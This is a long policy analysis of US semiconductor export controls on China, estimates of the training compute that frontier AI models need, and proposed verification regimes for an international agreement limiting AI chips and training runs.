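Fuller expected strict licensing and a lack of servicing to eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm. Instead, SMIC used imported tools to move to a denser process. This could mean that licensing stayed too loose or Fuller overestimated what strict controls could do. Like Fuller, Allen dislikes half measures. He says they give China almost as much reason to replace foreign suppliers as strict controls would, but deliver few of the benefits.

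No one can observe how China would have developed without export controls, and comparing different products within China does not solve the problem. Allen notes that the country has made its greatest progress where there were no controls, but governments tend to restrict the products that are hardest to copy, and progress on those would have been slower anyway. Comparing the years before and after 2022 is also unreliable, because about $150 billion in public funding, government orders to buy domestic products and a boom in fab construction affected the same figures.

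The two sides also measure different things. Controls can increase the share of Chinese tools in Chinese fabs and still leave those fabs with worse equipment than they would have had otherwise. Without controls, SMIC would probably own EUV machines and make better chips, but it would depend on ASML for the machines. The controls have probably both slowed China's progress at the leading edge and given its toolmakers customers they need to improve.

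### Rare earths and allied interests

China has a similar hold over the United States through rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, among other things. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, including two critical for magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October it added more elements and extended the controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

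Beijing paused the October measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licenses remain in force. Beijing has separately suspended restrictions on exports of other critical minerals to the United States until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

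The United States suspended one of its own controls on the same timetable. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, making it harder for them to buy through another firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule after about six weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved the end of that suspension to January 10 as well. China thus won relief from an American control by threatening the supply of metals, without having to improve its chips.

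Allied governments have other reasons to hold back. If only the United States bans a type of tool, a Japanese or Dutch competitor may sell it to the Chinese fab instead. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024), said that Japanese companies had gained a lot of business in China after American firms had to withdraw their staff. Washington has also asked its allies to stop servicing some advanced tools in China, which would cost allied companies revenue from machines already sold.

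In testimony to the US Congress, McGuire (2025) argued that the controls had slowed China but that Dutch and Japanese rules still let China's advanced fabs obtain essential tools, parts and servicing. Senators have proposed compelling allies to match the American restrictions. The November rule threatens import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats may work, but they also give allied companies a reason to avoid American parts.

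American toolmakers now supply some of their sales to China from abroad, which avoids export controls that cover only goods made in the United States. Allen estimates that in 2016 the three largest sold 1.1 times as much equipment to China as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which implies that only about a third of their sales to China were still shipped from the United States. Industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid those controls. US rules can also apply to products made abroad, but then the government has to track factories in Singapore and Malaysia.

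### Policy has often given way first

The United States loosened its controls on finished AI chips before China had overcome the industrial barriers to making comparable ones. When it licensed H200 exports to China, Huawei's newest processor was about half as fast as the H200, and China still could not make HBM in volume. The restriction on chips of that class had lasted a little over three years. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months and was never enforced, and the first ban on the H20 lasted three months.

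Controls on the chipmaking tools that are hardest to make have held up much better than controls on AI chips. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has tightened its rules on DUV machines. ASML has no competitor in EUV that could take the sales it gives up, and regulators have only one main exporter to watch. With AI chips, Washington can trade access for concessions, and the seller has strong reasons to lobby for that access. Even so, the tool controls came too late to stop China from buying the machines SMIC now uses to make its best chips.

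Officials' incentives also weaken enforcement. ABC News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau's own announcement of a tighter rule on remote access, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

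The H200 decision is a failure if the controls are meant to deny China a fixed level of computing power, but it may not be if they are meant to preserve a lead over China. Nvidia had two newer generations of processors by 2026, so selling the H200 could still leave China behind. Before 2022, US policy on chipmaking tools worked in roughly this way, letting China buy better equipment after a delay of several years.

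A government can also reverse a bad policy, as the November rule did for rented computing, but it cannot restore a technical barrier that Chinese engineers have overcome. The reversal also does not recover chips and machines already delivered. It should soon become clearer how firmly Washington will apply the new rule. The pauses on rare earths and the Affiliates Rule both end on January 10, 2027, just over five weeks before data centers that serve Chinese companies must have their licenses.

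## Measurements of the compute that frontier models need

Export controls can deny China an AI capability only while China cannot obtain the compute that the capability requires. Chip forecasts estimate how much compute China can obtain, but researchers have to study the models themselves to estimate how much a capability requires. That amount keeps falling because developers find better training methods.

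### How fast the requirement falls

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers have to compare models from different years, which is awkward because tests wear out. Early language models all fail a hard mathematics test and current ones all pass an easy reading test, so neither test shows how far apart the models are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

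score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Two models can be compared even if they were never scored on the same test, as long as other models and tests connect them. Ho and colleagues analyzed 1,324 scores and found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

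Some of that gain comes from larger training runs and some from better methods. To separate the two, they wrote capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the method. Models that share a recipe and differ only in size have the same b, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data for this, and their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To hold capability constant while b rises by 0.297, ln F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, about six, each year.

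The remaining 0.25 units a year would require training compute to grow 4.5-fold a year. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports a similar growth rate for notable models since 2010, about 4.3-fold a year.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure but found no good reason to discard it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

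They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. But Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A rival with few chips would then gain less than the leader from the same published idea, so the sixfold figure may be too high for China even if it is right for American companies.

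### What the newest models used

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so most figures are outside estimates. The highest figure from Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest.

In December, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used.

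In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. This objection is sound, since the disclosure gives no figure for any particular model. Nesov's own guess for the first version of Claude Fable 5 was 3 × 10²⁶.

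Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Laws in California and New York use that number to define frontier models, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

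### A run of 10²⁶ operations on Huawei's chips

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second performs 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million H100-days. The 240,000 processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026 are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, which together would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days.

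This estimate is the best case for Huawei, because no one will have all 240,000 processors in one place and they will be produced over the course of a year. Processors must also exchange results constantly during training, so a slow network or a failed part can leave thousands of them idle. Huawei put the speed of 100,000 chips linked by its existing method at 20% of their peak, which doubles the training time to 49 days. Immature software can also stop a run altogether, as DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Ascend chips shows.

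The owners also want these chips for other work, such as answering customers' questions. If only a quarter of them were free and they ran at 20% of peak, the run would take about 195 days. That is slow, but a government that gave the project priority could still finish it within a year. Training a model on the scale estimated for GPT-6 Astra would take about 230 days even with all the chips running at 40% of peak, or about 460 days at 20%.

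### How long a rival needs to reach a fixed capability

Algorithmic progress and chip production both bring a rival closer to a fixed target. Suppose a capability takes N operations to train now and the rival can put R operations into one run. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the requirement after t years is N / aᵗ. If the rival's compute grows by a factor of g each year, its budget is then R × gᵗ. The rival reaches the capability after T years, when the two are equal:

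N / aᵀ = R × gᵀ

N / R = (a × g)ᵀ

T = ln(N/R) / ln(a × g)

With a 100-fold gap, a = 6 and g = 2, T is 4.61 / 2.48, or about 1.9 years. Doubling each year (g = 2) is a reasonable guess for China, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double from 800,000 processors in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The table shows the time to close a 100-fold gap across the range of estimates for algorithmic progress.

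| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Rival's compute frozen (g = 1) | Doubling yearly (g = 2) | Tripling yearly (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | Never | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 50 | 1.2 years | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |

At the central estimate, freezing a rival's compute delays the rival by less than nine months compared with letting its compute double every year. Destroying or withholding nine-tenths of its starting compute adds about 11 months. Controls can therefore delay a rival from reaching a fixed capability, but every further 11 months of delay requires another tenfold cut in compute.

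If China used a tenth of those 120,000 H100-equivalents for one 100-day training run at 40% of peak throughput, the run would perform 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 23 times as large. With a = 6 and g = 2, China could match that model in about 15 months.

The formula assumes that the rival learns of new methods immediately. If the rival is always d years behind in methods, the numerator becomes ln(N/R) + d × ln a. A half-year delay adds only about four months to the result, because the rival still benefits from all methods more than half a year old. Secrecy would help the leader more if it kept important methods private for years.

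### Why the leader can stay ahead

A rival that reaches today's capability in two years will find that the leader has moved on. If the leader starts with L operations and its compute grows by a factor of h each year, better methods multiply what both sides get from their chips. The gain a therefore cancels out of the ratio between them:

(L × hᵗ × aᵗ) / (R × gᵗ × aᵗ) = (L/R) × (h/g)ᵗ

If h is 4 and g is 2, a 100-fold gap grows to about 360-fold by the time the rival reaches the old target. A growth factor of 4 is plausible. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending had grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect proxy, because prices change and some of the money goes to serving customers.

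A large gap in compute produces a smaller gap in ability. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a 100-fold compute advantage adds 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units, which equals about 17 months of progress at the frontier. A 360-fold advantage equals about 22 months. To extend its lead by those five months, the leader has to buy 3.6 times as many chips relative to its rival.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same pattern in terms of money. Its measure, "compute efficiency", relates spending on training to the performance of the finished model, and reflects both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. By then, someone with $5 could build that classifier (the *access effect*), and someone with $1,000 could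 build a better one (the *performance effect*). As efficiency improves, more people gain access to each capability, but the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first.

They start by assuming that everyone has equal access to improvements. Export controls make access to hardware unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming that the Huawei chip costs $20,000. The two are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Leading companies can widen the gap by keeping their best methods secret.

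The performance effect also weakens when a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain, so a laggard can catch up completely. Some dangerous uses may have a similar ceiling, because a model that can already help design a working biological weapon does not need to improve much to be a threat. In direct competition, such as financial trading, even a slight advantage may instead win most of the reward.

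A lead also gives its holder time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could use its models to find and repair software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defense. The lead that export controls preserve is therefore more useful against some threats than others.

### What scarce compute still limits

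Anthropic can train leading models with modest runs and still be short of chips, partly because a single run accounts for only a small share of its computing bill. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $175 million. By Josh You's count, Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was just under $10 billion, enough for 57 such runs. Much of that computing served customers, but developers also use compute to test many ideas that never reach a finished model.

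Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this work, devised by Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

AI research needs researchers to propose ideas and compute to test them. A rival with equally good researchers but a twenty-fifth of the compute would progress at 0.04^0.45, or a little under a quarter, of the leader's pace. If AI agents did all the research and ran on the same scarce chips, the rival would also have a twenty-fifth of the leader's research labor, and its pace would fall to 4% of the leader's. The exponents are assumptions, and a rival can also copy methods that others have already tested.

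Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. If a method helps only at large scale, as Davidson describes, a laboratory with few chips may test it, see no benefit and discard it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that even OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute to expand the later stages of training on a model as large as GPT-4.5, although expanding those stages gave better returns.

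Those later stages now account for much of the improvement in AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o and the later reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below both reasoning models.

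Huawei is less disadvantaged here than in ordinary training, because generating long attempts depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT roughly matches the H100 in bandwidth, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many of these chips Huawei can make.

A finished model also needs chips to run. If two countries have equally good models and one has 25 times as much suitable hardware, that country can run about 25 times as many agents for software, cyber operations or research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, so counts of H100-equivalents probably understate the advantage of a country that can buy newer chips.

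Agents already do a lot of the research at leading companies. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the average OpenAI researcher's agents now do 5.7 working days of activity per day, up from 0.5. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. If such agents speed up algorithmic progress, the leader's extra chips will produce better methods as well as larger models. Those methods would eventually reduce the compute needed by everyone who learned them, including the rival.

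### The gap between Chinese and American models

Published measurements of China's position in 2026 seem to contradict one another. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had just topped a ranking of models that carry out programming tasks on their own. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla study that found a similarly small lag.

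By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. In early December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January, according to Huxiu.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. On the curve that Ho and colleagues used, the same gap in ability can produce scores of 95% and 88% on an easy test but 73% and 50% on a harder one. Artificial Analysis had revised its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for agents, which exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. But the tests do not explain all of the difference, because new American models raised the top score by seven points in little more than a month, while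 the best Chinese score rose by one.

Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage on this index. GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01. Comparisons of released models may understate the American lead, since Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own capability index, though Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

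The lag is still shorter than the difference in chips would suggest. By Ho and colleagues' scale, four months of frontier progress corresponds to a threefold gap in compute, and nine months to a 12-fold gap. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, which would imply a lag of about 13 months if both used equally good methods. Chinese companies may get more out of each chip, and they can catch up in other ways, such as renting foreign computing. The conversion from compute to months is also rough, because k comes from older Llama models and excludes most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

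Chinese developers have described a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers consumed most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote enormous compute to research. Developers have an incentive to blame a lag on chips, but these statements fit the evidence that scarcity limits experiments more than it limits any single training run.

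China also divides its chips among many developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese companies. Splitting Huawei's whole 2026 output equally among 20 developers would give each about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks, but little compute would be left for experiments during that time. Beijing could concentrate the chips in one or two companies, but it would lose the competition that Gul considers a strength.

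### Distillation and open weights

A developer can avoid some of the work of finding good training data by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can take very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of answers takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 175 H100s could do that in a day. The developer must already have a capable base model and must have access to the stronger model for long enough to collect its answers.

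American companies can restrict that access by closing suspicious accounts or hiding a model's detailed reasoning. Ahmed names a crackdown on distillation as one cause of China's recent difficulties, alongside export controls and immature Chinese chips and software. If American companies keep their strongest models for internal research, Chinese developers cannot query those models to distill them, and the lag will grow even if the chip gap does not. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because these models also benefit from the compute used to train the stronger model, which can make their developers look more efficient than they are.

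When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model without repeating the training run. Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer cannot take the weights back. China currently gains little from American releases, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It gains more from its own releases, because dozens of companies can build on one company's training run instead of using scarce chips to repeat the work. Stolen weights would have a similar effect and could include models that American companies never release. A country that copied the best model would still need chips to run it, so with fewer chips it could deploy far fewer agents than the country that trained it.

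## Proposals for a regime with several chip suppliers

Export controls fail once China has a large enough separate supply chain. Limits agreed among the chipmaking powers could still work, because they could in principle cover every fab in the world.

Governments are unlikely to accept limits they cannot check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state holding back alone could fall behind its rivals, so it needs evidence that they are holding back too. Designers of compute regimes have therefore concentrated on verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that already exist. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations and six track chip production, but only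 three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment.

### Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs

The scheme that many later designs build on comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It would let one government check whether another had secretly trained a model that broke agreed rules, without seeing the model itself:

1. Firmware, the control software built into each AI chip, occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
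2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners and ask for the training record that matches each saved copy.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors rerun short stretches of the training to check that the record is genuine.

Random checks are powerful because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of a country's chips and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

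P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a training run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But inspectors cannot sample a chip that is missing from the directory. Shavit also left open the problem of finding a method for checking the records that is both efficient and provably hard to fool.

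Shavit would make the directory complete by tracking chips from the fabs onward. Fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips at 14 nm or finer in 2023. An international body would monitor their production lines, perhaps with cameras on key machines, and then follow each wafer through cutting and packaging to the chip's final owner. The last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing on the way.

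Shavit assumes that countries can detect each other's new fabs, for instance by watching the supply of lithography equipment. This monitoring works well while ASML and Nikon make nearly all the advanced machines. But Aishengna's deliveries to SMIC never cross a border or appear in a foreign company's accounts. A regime that includes a mature Chinese supply chain would therefore need inspectors at Chinese toolmakers as well as Chinese fabs.

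### Registries and location checks

A registry like the one Sastry and colleagues proposed is only as good as the checks behind it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten checks on exported chips and their users that the United States could introduce within about a year. One measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

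greatest possible distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometers of the server. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. The method also depends on keeping each chip's secret key secure, and it gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these delay checks and on-site inspections as highly effective and checks of shipping documents as weak. Inspections are expensive, so they would use them only for risky exports and when a cheaper check finds something odd. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff and money, they would leave much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors.

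All these checks work only if the seller can make them a condition of sale. Washington can impose such a condition on Nvidia's customers but not on Huawei's. Nvidia supplied just over half of the AI processors shipped in China in 2025, so even perfect checks on its chips would have missed the rest. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments could later use the same methods to monitor an international agreement. Under such an agreement, China would have to apply them to its own chips.

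### On-chip mechanisms

Some designers want the chip itself to enforce the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. In one design, thousands of small security circuits on the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with each computation, and the chip needs a new license when the allowance runs out. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

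The mechanism therefore takes up little chip area, but it is much harder to secure against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Ansari argues that the mechanism only has to make tampering evident, as seals and cameras do at nuclear sites, since inspectors can then follow up. Even so, the mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least developed. These include metering a chip's operations, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes as a way to stop training runs above an agreed size.

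Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A program that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project's methods give a date between 2032 and 2038 for Chinese production of 7 nm chips with domestic DUV machines, so China might stop needing foreign lithography machines at about the time the mechanisms became common.

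An on-chip mechanism works only on chips whose makers install it. Nvidia would probably comply with an American law requiring one, while Huawei would need an order from the Chinese government, and other governments would want proof that Huawei had obeyed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists checks that new chips carry the agreed mechanism, along with fab inspections and verified fab shutdowns.

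### A treaty that covers the fabs

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated at more than 900 times that limit. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every site with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site.

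Inspectors would track new chips from the fabrication of logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through packaging to installation. Any plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The two lead governments could also cap the world's yearly output, so that no member could build up enough spare capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips, because a fab can keep producing for much longer than the few years a chip is useful. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but Washington and Beijing would both have to approve each transfer of tools for making AI chips. Taken literally, this gives China a veto over ASML's deliveries to TSMC in Arizona, and the United States a veto over Aishengna's deliveries to SMIC. The draft also restricts research on better ways to make AI chips, which could leave Chinese fabs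 several generations behind TSMC's for as long as the treaty lasts. China would probably want something substantial in return. The United States would also make a large concession, because the treaty gives up the American lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues admit.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state. The draft uses a solution from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

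Inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues would use features such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits specialized for multiplying matrices. Checking for HBM is not enough, because about half the processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use slower memory.

### Counting fabs, stocks and small clusters

A leading-edge fab is one of the hardest industrial sites to hide. Thousands of construction workers need several years to build one. It holds some 2,000 process tools, and many of their suppliers also send engineers to maintain them. It draws power day and night, needs a steady supply of very pure gases and chemicals, and employs thousands of people with rare skills. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today.

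Inspectors who know where a fab is still don't know how many AI chips it makes. A module that starts 20,000 wafers a month can fit about 14.4 million H100-sized processors on a year's wafers. If inspectors counted every wafer but misjudged the yield by one percentage point, their count of working processors would be off by 144,000 a year. They would have to count finished chips and compare the total with the supply of memory and packaging.

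Chips that have already left the fab are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have a known owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Many older chips also lack the security features that Shavit's scheme requires. New production will make these older chips a smaller share of the world's compute, but Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

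Satellites can find most data centers with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the MIRI treaty would require finding much smaller clusters. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The treaty would therefore have to rely on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers to find clusters of that size.

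*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for data centers. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so the size of any one data center matters less. Most data centers also contain no AI chips, and governments would resist inspections of the ones that hold their secrets.

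### Effects of new suppliers and falling compute needs

| Approach | More foundries among US allies | Mature Chinese supply chain | Falling compute needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | More governments must cooperate | Cannot deny China chips | Smaller leaks matter |
| Location checks on exports | Work if every exporter requires them | Miss Chinese-made chips | More small shipments to check |
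| On-chip mechanisms | Every designer must install them | Need Beijing's order and outside proof | Allowances must shrink |
| Shavit's scheme | More fabs to monitor | Needs access to Chinese fabs and toolmakers | Untracked old chips may be enough |
| MIRI treaty | More fabs to monitor | Needs China as a member, which could leave and keep producing | Needs limits on AI research |

New foundries in US-allied countries are the mildest of the three changes. If Rapidus, Terafab and a dozen other fabs joined the two dozen that Shavit counted, inspectors would still have fewer than 50 to monitor, compared with the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. The new owners would also depend on ASML and other toolmakers, so the toolmakers' governments could withhold machines and parts from a fab that refused inspection.

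Even if China had a mature supply chain, inspectors could count its chips about as well as anyone else's, provided China admitted them. But if it later expelled them, other countries could no longer stop its fabs by withholding parts. The agreement would last only as long as China preferred it to an open race, or feared sanctions and sabotage enough to stay.

Falling compute needs weaken every approach, even if the number of suppliers never changes. Suppose training a dangerous model in a given time takes a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a cluster of 10,000 is enough after 2.1 years, and a cluster of 16 is enough after eight years. At the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the times are 1.3 and 4.9 years.

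This is why the MIRI draft would restrict not only large training runs but also research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. Inspectors could check this restriction less directly than any other in the draft, since a few people with modest computers can develop a new algorithm. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find such work.

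Fab inspections get harder more slowly than the search for hidden clusters does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as the compute needed to break the rules falls, because smaller, simpler plants would then be enough. Such a fab would still be easier to find than the small clusters that could break the rules by then, so the search for clusters would fail first.

### Whether temporary control buys time for an agreement

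Ball warns that each further control pushes rivals to build their own chips. This is plausible for any on-chip mechanism that Washington orders and Nvidia installs, since few Chinese companies would choose a chip that a foreign government can control. He also objects that requiring such a mechanism would put a security weakness in every advanced AI chip. He cites the wiretap access that US law requires of telephone networks, which helped Chinese hackers break into those networks.

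Shavit recommends open designs for the security circuits, which would let a suspicious government look for back doors, though the designs could still contain unnoticed flaws. Ball's point about incentives is weaker under an agreement. If Huawei had to install the same mechanism as Nvidia, a buyer could not avoid it by choosing Chinese chips.

Defenders of controls can accept that China will eventually have its own supply chain and still argue that a temporary regime allows time to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart come close to this argument when they note that export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join before monitoring can work. Delay also has a drawback, because Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread and supply bottlenecks loosen.

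The time is useful only if some form of verification is ready before denial fails. Inspectors could start visiting data centers as soon as governments let them in, and location checks would take about a year to set up. Both could be in place by 2028, when Epoch AI expects that Huawei would still make less than 5% as much compute as Nvidia if it were limited to Chinese memory. On-chip metering would probably arrive too late, so an early agreement would have to accept intrusive visits instead.

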